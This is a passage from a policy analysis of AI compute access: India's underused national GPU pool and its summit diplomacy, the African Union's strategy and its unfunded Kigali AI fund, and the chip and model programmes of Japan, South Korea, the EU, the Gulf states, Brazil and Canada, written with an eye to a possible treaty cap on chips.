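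By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 foundation model proposals to support, and the startup Sarvam AI had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The developers keep the intellectual property. India has therefore used its pool of chips mainly to build a national AI industry, and much less to give researchers and small firms cheap access.

### Why most of the chips have been idle

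Much of the pool was unused in early 2026. The Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use in February. A month later, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share in use at a fifth. The two figures may measure different things. The personal website veda.ng relays an Economic Times report that IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of the 33,099 GPUs companies had committed, and that users were running 7,418 of them.

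Telecomlive blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Even at ₹92 an hour each, 1,000 H100s would cost a startup about ₹66 million, or more than $700,000, for a month. People in the industry interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) had other complaints. One consultant said a seven-day cap on leases puts fine-tuning runs at risk, because the lease can end before the work is finished. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, said much of the pool is better suited to running models than to training leading ones. He also thought India was short of training data in its own languages, which more chips would not fix.

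The government was still trying to solve the problem in October. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. Officials therefore planned to let the companies sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In the new round for 10,000 GPUs, the government would also buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to users as they applied, so taxpayers would bear the risk of idle chips instead of the companies.

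The shortage of users suggests that India's most urgent problem in 2026 was getting its idle chips used. India could still need more compute than it has. Rules, prices and the mix of chips may be holding back demand, and week-long leases don't suit developers who need thousands of chips for months.

### The pool beside the world's largest clusters

xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, about five times as many as India's whole pool a year later. Colossus is also a single system, while the Indian chips are spread among many companies, so nobody could use them all for one training run. The largest allocation on record seems to be Sarvam's, which veda.ng, again relaying press reports, puts at 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 2% of the number of chips in Colossus.

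If every GPU in the pool matched an H100, the pool would have held about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google would have held about 130 times as much. The true figures are uncertain because the pool's GPUs range from the L4 to the B200 and the government has not published a full breakdown.

The size of the public pool also doesn't reliably indicate how many chips there will be in India. In August 2026 Yotta, one of the pool's suppliers, said it would order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). If Nvidia delivers them, Yotta alone will own two and a half times as many GPUs as the entire pool, and its GPUs will be newer. If a treaty capped national holdings, India's baseline would depend heavily on whether the treaty took effect before or after such deliveries.

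Foreign companies designed all of these chips. Digital India acknowledges the problem when it describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country". India has approved 12 semiconductor projects to reduce its dependence on imports, and three have begun commercial production. But the minister's August reply did not mention any that would make leading AI chips.

### What India asked for at its summit

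India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Officials from many countries prepared it in seven working groups, including one on "democratizing AI resources". Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant at India's statistics ministry, chaired this group with Kenya and Egypt. He said most countries were seeking "agency in AI" as well as access to it, according to Digital Watch's record of one summit session, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). This is close to the G77's demand that developing countries be more than consumers.

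Garg called compute "today's defining barrier" and wanted it to be affordable, reliable and less concentrated in a few places. His group proposed a platform called MAITRI, a Hindi word for friendship, through which countries would share compute, data and open models. The platform partly aimed to use existing machines more fully and make it cheaper to arrange access to them. Garg described it as voluntary and non-binding, and each country could adopt the parts it wanted. He named no country that had agreed to supply chips for it.

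The summit's main political text, the New Delhi Declaration, has two short paragraphs on the subject. In the first, the governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) "recognize the importance" of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that all countries can develop and use AI. They do not define AI resources, mention chips or say who should provide anything.

In the second paragraph the governments "take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. They also call it a "voluntary and non-binding framework". Its stated aims are to widen access to the basic resources for AI, encourage innovation that suits local needs and make countries' AI sectors more resilient, all "while respecting national laws". Those laws presumably include export controls. A government could therefore endorse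 the Declaration, reject everything in the Charter and keep blocking chip sales without breaking any commitment.

The New Delhi Declaration's weak wording probably helped India attract so many endorsements. It had 88 on 21 February 2026, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. A later, undated list has 89: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, China and Russia. India therefore persuaded the United States and China, the two largest holders of AI compute, to agree that access matters. This is useful in future negotiations, but neither country took on any duty to provide access.

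On 20 February researchers at Kalpa Impact, an Indian organisation, released a draft report on opening up computational resources for "new AI futures". The research had informed Garg's working group. Sushant Kumar, who presented the draft, asked for comments and said the team would work through them over the following months. Governments did not adopt the report.

### Did the summit produce any compute?

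The obvious criticism of the summit is that it gave no country any chips. The Declaration contains no pledge of computing time or money and does not mention the $3 billion fund that Guterres called for in New Delhi. Vaishnaw made the most definite promise of new hardware, but those GPUs were for India.

Some speakers on the panel after Garg's speech also doubted the approach. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds AI projects, compared "AI diffusion" to trickle-down economics and argued that institutions would have to intervene to spread the benefits of AI. Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public interest AI, worried that countries would build "white elephant" data centres and then hardly use them. India's experience with its own pool lends some support to his warning.

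Garg defended the voluntary design by arguing that countries differ in their needs, languages and laws, so each should be able to adapt the platform. Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation, which took part in the working group's preparations, pointed to India's pool as proof that sharing compute was already "operational". Both points have merit. India has shown that a government can organise a large shared pool for much less than a leading cluster costs. But the pool serves Indian users, so it is evidence that the model can work in one country, and it does not answer the complaint that other countries received nothing.

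Meeting Africa's present demand for compute might take only a small share of India's chips. Shikoh Gitau, another speaker, who runs an African technology company, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has about 5% of that. About 285 GPUs running all year would supply the full amount. That is less than 1% of India's pool, which had thousands of idle chips at the time. Demand would probably rise if compute were cheaper, and Gitau expected it to grow to 7.5 million hours over three years. Delays caused by distance matter for live services but hardly at all for training a model, though Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance warned that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical to share compute between India and Indonesia. Laws that keep data inside a country's borders are a more serious problem.

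India opened its pool to foreigners later in the year, but at commercial rates, to keep its suppliers profitable. The government does not appear to have offered other developing countries a free or discounted share, which would have been a modest form of benefit sharing.

### Limits, licensing and Pax Silica

Indian governments have generally resisted binding rules on AI. In April 2023, shortly after researchers and executives called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Vaishnaw's ministry told parliament it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. India came closest to licensing in March 2024, when the ministry told online platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Startups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. In November 2025 the ministry concluded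 that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, and published governance guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures.

The New Delhi Declaration follows the same approach. Its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation, and does not mention pauses, licences or caps. India wrote it to attract as many governments as possible, so it is better evidence of what India was content to sign than of the strictest limits it would accept.

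All of these statements concern rules for companies or general principles. A treaty that mainly restrained American and Chinese stockpiles would be different, and India might see some advantage in it. Vaishnaw said in May 2025 that technology "should not be left in the hands of a few", but he was explaining why India had built a shared pool, and he proposed spreading access more widely and did not suggest restraining the leaders. India refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else, so a chip limit that let countries keep their existing stockpiles would face the same objection from India.

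At the time of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. Membership lets India join discussions among the countries that control much of the chip supply chain. It may also make American officials more willing to approve exports to India, but it does not guarantee India any chips.

The drawbacks are political and harder to measure. India can still buy from China and make its own rules, but it now has more to lose if it does either in a way Washington dislikes. It may also find it awkward to press the G77's complaint about technology restrictions while belonging to a group led by the United States, which imposes the most important ones. If the United States and its partners proposed a chip limit, India would probably try to shape it from inside the group, and would have less reason to side with states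 that have no such access.

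## What do the African Union's strategies ask for?

The African Union (AU) wants Africa to have its own computing power, data and trained people, and expects African governments and companies to provide most of the money. Its ministers adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. In 2025, 52 African states signed a declaration that promised a $60 billion AI fund, but by late 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had paid into it. Neither document proposes a limit on AI chips, though the AU wants to take part in global debates about existential risk.

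### The continental strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers 2025 to 2030. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the union's 55 member states, adopted it in Accra in July 2024. Each government decides how to turn it into national policy.

The African Union concludes that Africa must invest in compute. It reports that most African countries have no powerful GPU machines in their universities and research institutes. Research networks could connect these institutions to machines abroad, but poor bandwidth and rules that require data to stay in the country make this difficult. The AU also reports that Africa had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023 and was meeting about 10% of its own demand for them.

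Its recommendations on compute are much weaker than this diagnosis would suggest. The AU proposes to support "analysis" of what computing platforms Africa needs, and to hold forums that encourage investment in data infrastructure. It sets no target for chips and gives no budget. Its proposals on data are more developed. The AU says a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans, and it wants governments to open up their data, share it across borders and create regional data pools for training models.

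The AU notes that power cuts are common in most of its member states and that generators are often the main supply. It suggests exploring renewable power for data centres. Africa generates only 3% of the world's electricity, and South Africa and North Africa account for 65% of the continent's supply but have less than a fifth of its people, according to *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank.

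The plans for skills include coding in schools, specialised university courses and policies to keep AI experts from emigrating. They also include training for diplomats, because African delegations lack the expertise to take part in some technical discussions of AI governance. A government would need diplomats with this training to negotiate a treaty on chips.

The strategy's timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI. In 2025 and 2026 the AU planned to set up governance frameworks, help members write national strategies and look for money. It plans a review in 2027 and will start work on the core projects in 2028. If the leading AI systems keep doubling in power every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, they will be about 25 times as powerful at the start of 2028 as when the AU adopted the strategy.

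The African Union says funding should come mainly from African governments and companies, so that the resulting capabilities are sovereign. It also wants to create a regional fund with money from development banks, private investors and philanthropists, and asks foreign partners to help build computing capacity. It does not name a sum. The AU asks more of its own members than the G77 does, which directs most of its demands at richer countries.

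Those members have little money to spare. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists tight budgets, falling aid and competing priorities among the obstacles, and adds that AI's benefits take a long time to arrive. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, views the strategy more favourably. It argues that the AU treats missing infrastructure as a reason to act, and uses AI policy as a political tool to attract resources that might otherwise never come. On that view, whether the strategy attracts funding matters more than its lack of a chip target.

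### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

Ministers and officials signed the declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. The text, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), goes further on compute than the strategy. The signatories promise "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent, and affordable computing for universities, research centres and startups. They also promise regional data centres on a continental high-speed network and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI.

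The declaration does not define "sovereign". Regional data centres would let African governments decide who uses the machines and which data stay on the continent, but the chips would still come from the same few foreign suppliers.

A $60 billion Africa AI Fund, combining public, private and philanthropic money, is supposed to pay for this as well as for companies, training and research. It would be 20 times the size of the UN fund that Guterres called for. A tenth of the Africa fund would buy about 170,000 chips at Colossus's cost of $35,000 a chip, more than four times the number in India's national pool.

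Nine months later the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The declaration contains no funding formula or timetable, and does not divide the cost between governments, development banks and investors. In May 2025 a Senegalese official had said that nothing concrete would happen before the next AU summit, because the fund's governance was not transparent. That summit did not settle the matter. A Moroccan official was more hopeful and took the dollar figure as a sign that the plan was serious.

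The signatories' finances make large contributions unlikely. News Ghana, citing African Development Bank figures, reports that African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024 and that more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Governments also need the same money for roads, power and other basic infrastructure. ISS puts the continent's infrastructure needs at $130 billion to $170 billion a year and current investment at $80 billion.

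Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, formally established an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council is meant to oversee the fund, and its mandate is to make recommendations. Two months later, News Ghana still described its structure and authority as unclear.

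In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched another scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026) reports that by October the partners were starting to implement it in five countries. The scheme is about adopting AI and creating jobs, so only a small part of the money may go to chips.

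In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). His proposal suggests that the Kigali fund had not been attracting much money. The bank warned that same month that Africa was gaining little from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

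### Chips and computing time in Africa

The best-known private project belongs to Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In March 2025 it announced an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre full of AI chips. Cassava planned to install about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa first, and about 12,000 over three to four years as it expanded to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Even 12,000 GPUs would be less than a third of India's pool.

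Public machines add little. Morocco's Toubkal and South Africa's Lengau, the best-known African supercomputers, serve general science and consist mainly of ordinary processors.

The large cloud companies keep their best hardware outside Africa. In November 2026 Google listed no TPU zones in Africa, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026). Microsoft has two cloud regions in South Africa and Amazon has one, but both companies' largest GPU fleets are on other continents. African customers who need many chips at once therefore usually send their workloads abroad, which adds delay, network charges and legal work. South Africa's privacy law, for example, requires safeguards before personal data leave the country.

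Newzroom dot Africa also cites an industry estimate that Africa's data centres had a total capacity of nearly 300 megawatts in 2024, about what Colossus alone uses. The estimate may be low or out of date, since one South African operator, Teraco, now lists more than 200 megawatts across its own sites. Even if the continent's capacity is higher, a single leading AI system would use much of it.

In 2024, UNDP and Zindi, an African network of data scientists, reported that about 5% of Africa's AI practitioners had the compute they needed. This is the most widely quoted figure on access. Shikoh Gitau gave a similar estimate at the Delhi summit, but it measures computing time rather than people. Neither figure shows how many established companies lack the compute they need.

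Present demand is so small that modest donations can meet much of it. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that partners at the February 2026 forum announced they had distributed 1.5 million GPU-hours with Cineca, an Italian computing consortium, along with credits from Amazon and Microsoft. About 170 GPUs could supply that many hours in a year, which is 60% of the annual need Gitau estimated. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in October UNDP also signed a partnership with GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, that puts access to compute first.

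Donated time could meet much of the demand from researchers but would not satisfy the Kigali signatories' wish for sovereign infrastructure.

### Where member states differ

African governments have moved towards the Kigali position. A few years ago their AI policies dealt mostly with ethics, digital literacy and support for startups. When leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026, they were discussing cloud infrastructure and regional computing capacity (Ndege, 2026, *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*). But their priorities differ.

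**Nigeria** has made the most specific proposal for sharing. In October 2026 it suggested that African countries pool their computing resources so that researchers could do work too large for any one country (Whitehead 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). The proposal resembles the compute coalitions that Chatham House recommends and has the same weakness, since nearly all the partners are short of chips.

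**Egypt** puts more weight on economic returns. According to News Ghana, its second national strategy, from January 2025, aims for $42.7 billion a year and 30,000 AI professionals by 2030. **Kenya** emphasises control over its data and has been the most active in diplomacy. It negotiated for the G77 at the UN, and in 2024 it was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

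**Rwanda** presents itself as a place to test AI and a champion of using it responsibly. It hosted the Kigali summit, where Kagame said Africa must be "an active player" in AI as well as a market (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*). **South Africa** has the strongest commercial infrastructure, including the cloud regions and Teraco's largest campus. It also led Africa in a 2024 index of responsible AI, but scored only 27.61 out of 100.

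These differences could make a continental fund hard to run. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of African AI startup funding in the first quarter of 2025, according to an AU commissioner cited by News Ghana. Most of the fund's chips would probably go to those four countries if it put them where there are already customers, but spreading them across every region, as the declaration promises, might leave some idle, as has happened with many of India's. Smaller groups of countries have started to make their own arrangements, and the East African Community has committed its members to a regional AI fund.

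### Catastrophic risk and binding limits

The AU's writing on AI safety is mostly about security and social harm. Its strategy covers data breaches, cyberattacks, disinformation in elections, illegal surveillance and harm to women and children. The strategy also describes larger dangers. Generative AI could create physical risks once it is part of critical infrastructure and military systems, and a system that wrongly predicts a conflict could lead each side to raise its threat posture in response to the other.

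The African Union also wants its Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". In that recommendation, the AU does not explain what the risks are or propose a way to reduce them. Its more concrete plans are an annual conference on AI safety and security, a centre of excellence to analyse risks, and African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term dangers.

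Three African governments, those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not commit governments to any limit. The Kigali signatories refer to the summit's outcomes and endorse an African scientific panel to study the risks and opportunities of AI, but their commitments concern growth, infrastructure and governance.

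The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, has taken the firmest official position on control. In a 2021 resolution, it called on states to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle. This does not amount to support for a cap on chips, because an AI system can be under human control whatever the size of the cluster it runs on.

Civil society groups have asked for binding rules. In July 2026 CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation for East and Southern Africa, published a joint statement by two coalitions it belongs to. The coalitions want a global moratorium on selling or using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want AI agreements to follow "common but differentiated responsibilities", the climate treaty principle that all countries share a duty but richer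 ones must do more. They take this to mean global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure in the Global South. They ask for bans on particular uses and for more public compute, but they don't propose limiting how much compute anyone owns.

### Would safety rules lock Africa out?

One fear is that rules written now would keep African countries permanently behind. According to ISS, some already argue that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa neither owns nor controls. The AU says most forums on AI governance meet in rich countries, which are expensive to travel to, and that African states have little representation in them. The resulting rules could favor companies that already have lawyers, auditors and large computing clusters, and the cost of complying could burden small African developers most. The G77 has similarly complained about standards that many countries cannot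 implement.

The AU's core projects do not start until 2028. If a treaty fixed each country's baseline before then, it would record Africa's holdings while they were close to zero, and African governments might need permission to build the data centres they promised in Kigali.

The opposing argument is that Africa has more to lose than most from unsafe AI. African countries mainly import AI systems, so they have little say in how developers build or test them. Many also have weak cyber defences, and the AU sees AI-made disinformation as a threat to elections and a cause of violence. Kenyan or Nigerian law has little power over a company training a model in Texas, but international rules could apply to it. The AU says that reducing these risks will take a concerted global effort.

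This argument is stronger for cyberattacks and disinformation than for an extreme catastrophe, which would presumably hurt rich countries as well. Its strength also depends on what the rules restrict. A cap on the largest clusters would allow everything African governments have planned so far, and could protect their citizens from systems they have no part in building. A general permit system for buying chips could delay purchases by a university in Kampala without making any leading developer more careful.

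## What do the middle powers want?

Middle powers want to help develop AI and to be sure that nobody can cut them off from it, while most G77 members are still asking for basic access. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are putting billions into their own chips and models, the Gulf states are buying many Nvidia chips, and Brazil and Canada are paying for public computing power. Researchers have proposed several ways for middle powers to pool their efforts.

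### Japan and South Korea

Japan's national project is Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, with 44 investors in all. The government will give it ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) this financial year and about ¥1 trillion over five years, according to Asia Times. Noetra is building models for robots and other machines, a field known as physical AI.

Its president, Hironobu Tamba, worries about losing access to foreign models. He said that if a factory's production line relied on one and a change in foreign law restricted the model's use, the line could stop. GENIAC (2026), a government AI programme, reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also spoke of the problems of relying on foreign AI and called for "an AI made in Japan that the world can trust".

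The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, thinks Japan's best chance lies in data that few other countries have, from its factories, elder care, disaster response and the clean-up of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Noetra is not trying to match OpenAI's general-purpose models, but Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that his ministry hopes the project will help Japan catch up with the United States and China in physical AI.

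Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until then, the company will use Japanese providers' machines. The site will have 140 megawatts of capacity, according to NVIDIA (2026). That is a little under half of what xAI's Colossus needed in 2025. Rubin chips are much more powerful than H100s, but even if each one equaled ten H100s, the cluster would have only about a twentieth of the computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025.

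South Korea wants a national AI model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best, and in 2025 it began a competition to develop one. Teams from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the government expects to pick two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Each finalist is due to get 1,000 GPUs for the year.

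Officials lost confidence in that plan after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They now want a second, much larger project alongside the first, described in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The government would invest ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion), probably through a jointly owned company, and participating firms would have to match it. The government would take shares instead of giving grants, so that the public gets part of any profit.

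Most of the money, ₩3.9 trillion, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, or about $290,000 per GPU. The government paid about $85,000 per GPU for 13,000 GPUs in an earlier purchase, listed in the OECD's policy database as the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). The new budget presumably covers much more than the chips, such as buildings, power and running costs.

The frontier project is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which anyone can download. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also wants it to help defend the country against cyberattacks. Critics doubt that South Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national model if the frontier project produces a better one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what it is aiming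 for, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

South Korea starts from a stronger position than most middle powers. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, which would be more than half of the 13 from outside the United States and China. NVIDIA (2025) announced in October that South Korea would also add more than 260,000 of its GPUs, including over 50,000 for the government's programme and at least 50,000 for Samsung. These are NVIDIA's own figures for planned sales, and deliveries may fall short.

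### The European Union's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together the seven would hold at least 600,000. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen member states have agreed to take part in the purchase.

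Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave the political reason in September 2025: "A European AI is essential for our future independence."

Companies will finance and build the EU's AI gigafactories, and public authorities will commit in advance to buying computing time. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. The operator can then show its lenders that it has a guaranteed customer, but it must find other customers for the rest of its capacity.

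The Commission estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The headline total is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Much of this is uncertain, as the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a budget it has not yet adopted.

The tender has also started slowly. In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November the EU's supercomputing body extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their budgets and commit money, according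 to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). This second delay is more worrying, because some of the governments that want gigafactories had evidently not yet found the funds for them.

The original schedule was to choose the winners in early 2027 and open the sites within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The earliest realistic opening date is therefore about mid-2028. On current trends, by then the largest system will be about 20 times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025. Newer chips would make up part of the difference, but a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would probably still be well behind the leading systems.

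The gigafactories may not make Europe very independent either. The tender allows large cloud companies from outside Europe to be major customers and exempts the services they provide from some sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the customers most able to make the sites profitable are the American companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The chips will probably be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

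Even so, European researchers and public bodies would have a guaranteed share of the computing time, in buildings under European law. This would help if a foreign cloud company withdrew its service, but not much if the United States stopped selling chips and Europe wanted to expand or replace its machines.

### The Gulf states, Brazil and Canada

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are using their money and energy to become hosts for AI. They buy chips under American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Each licence covers nearly as many chips as India's national pool, and the GB300 is newer than most of the chips in that pool.

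The Emirates have larger plans. In May 2025 they and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building and American companies will share. At full size it would need about half as much power as all the world's AI chips did in January 2026. Abu Dhabi also trains its own models, including the Falcon family. The Gulf states are thus becoming important to American companies but still depend on American permission, and they may hope that their importance will make that dependence less risky.

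Brazil and Canada have chosen public compute on a smaller scale. Brazil's national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 has a total budget of about R$23 billion ($4 billion) and includes a supercomputer that the government wants to rank among the world's five most powerful.

In 2024 Canada committed C$2 billion to what it calls sovereign compute. Up to C$1 billion of this is for public supercomputers, C$700 million for commercial data centres and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. Neither Canada nor Brazil is budgeting for a leading cluster. Their programmes are closer to what the G77 wants for its poorer members, although both countries can pay for it themselves.

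### A shared frontier model

The most ambitious proposal for cooperation, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), calls for mid-sized economies to train advanced models together, as European countries built Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several people at Oxford.

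They argue that these countries otherwise have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can restrict the service, copy sensitive data or raise the price. If they use less AI to avoid this, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model and then each run their own copy.

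**Who would join.** Abecassis and colleagues name no founding members, but European machines would provide much of the compute. They also expect the project to attract researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many are available, since it includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return.

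Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of hardware for a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, and the cost of one leading training run from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. They give no total budget for the partnership, but a serious developer also needs many experiments and several training runs, so the partnership would need tens of billions of dollars, and more each year to keep up.

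The plan's weakest point is that the machines it relies on do not exist yet. Known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States held the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with nearly 1.1 million in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European gigafactories by 2027 to close some of the gap, but the EU has not yet chosen anyone to build them. They concede in a footnote that the plan assumes continued access to chips that American companies largely control.

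A sceptic could also ask why these countries should train a frontier model when they can download Chinese or American ones for free. Abecassis and colleagues accept that some open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain capabilities, and that this is good enough for many businesses. But they respond that a government may stop the release of open models once they threaten national security. That is a reasonable worry, but it is a clearer argument for insuring against the loss of open models than for trying to match the leaders every year.

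### Modular sovereignty

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more selective plan, which it calls "modular sovereignty". AI depends on a series of layers, from minerals and chips to data, models and applications, and no middle power can control them all. Countries would build enough capacity in the most important layers to cope with losing one supplier, and keep buying from the United States and China in the others.

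Members would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, but each country would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on physical AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence. Chinese robots are often cheaper, but a government may refuse to let a Chinese company control its power grid, however low the price.

Brookings suggests that a small group of governments and companies start with a joint project around Noetra. Europe, Japan and South Korea would form the core, and Canada, India, Britain, Australia and others could join later. Members would get access to the shared machines and technology in proportion to what they contributed. Major spending would need approval by a large majority, so that no single country could block it.

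The cost would be several hundred billion dollars over several years, which Brookings admits is far more than the tens of billions governments could plausibly provide through existing programmes. It proposes using money governments already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1% of that to the coalition's products would guarantee €20 billion in annual sales, twice the public money planned for all the gigafactories.

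This is also where the plan is most likely to fail. A German hospital would have to buy a Japanese system, and a Japanese railway would have to buy a European one, even when an American or Chinese product was cheaper or better. Trade rules limit such preferences, and governments tend to favour their own companies. Europe has tried something similar with Gaia-X, a shared cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies. Trust is also a problem. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts how Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

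The coalition would also still rely on Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests that its members jointly buy reserves of chips and support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, but does not expect this to close the gap in advanced compute.

### Compute coalitions

Chatham House recommends compute coalitions, the loosest form of pooling, which would be open to any group of interested countries. It does not estimate what they would cost. It calls the EU's wider AI plan an obvious example and also mentions an African AI factory initiative that charges customers in local currencies. Liu likewise prefers small groups of countries with different strengths to one country trying to build everything itself.

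A loose coalition is easy to start, but its members can leave or contribute very little. Pooling resources has been hard even for the EU, which has a common budget, shared laws and a permanent administration. A group without these would probably do best with a modest project, such as sharing one machine among universities, and would have trouble financing a cluster that costs billions.

### How they might see a limit on chips

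None of these programmes deals with a treaty limit on AI chips, so we can only infer these governments' likely reactions from what they are building.

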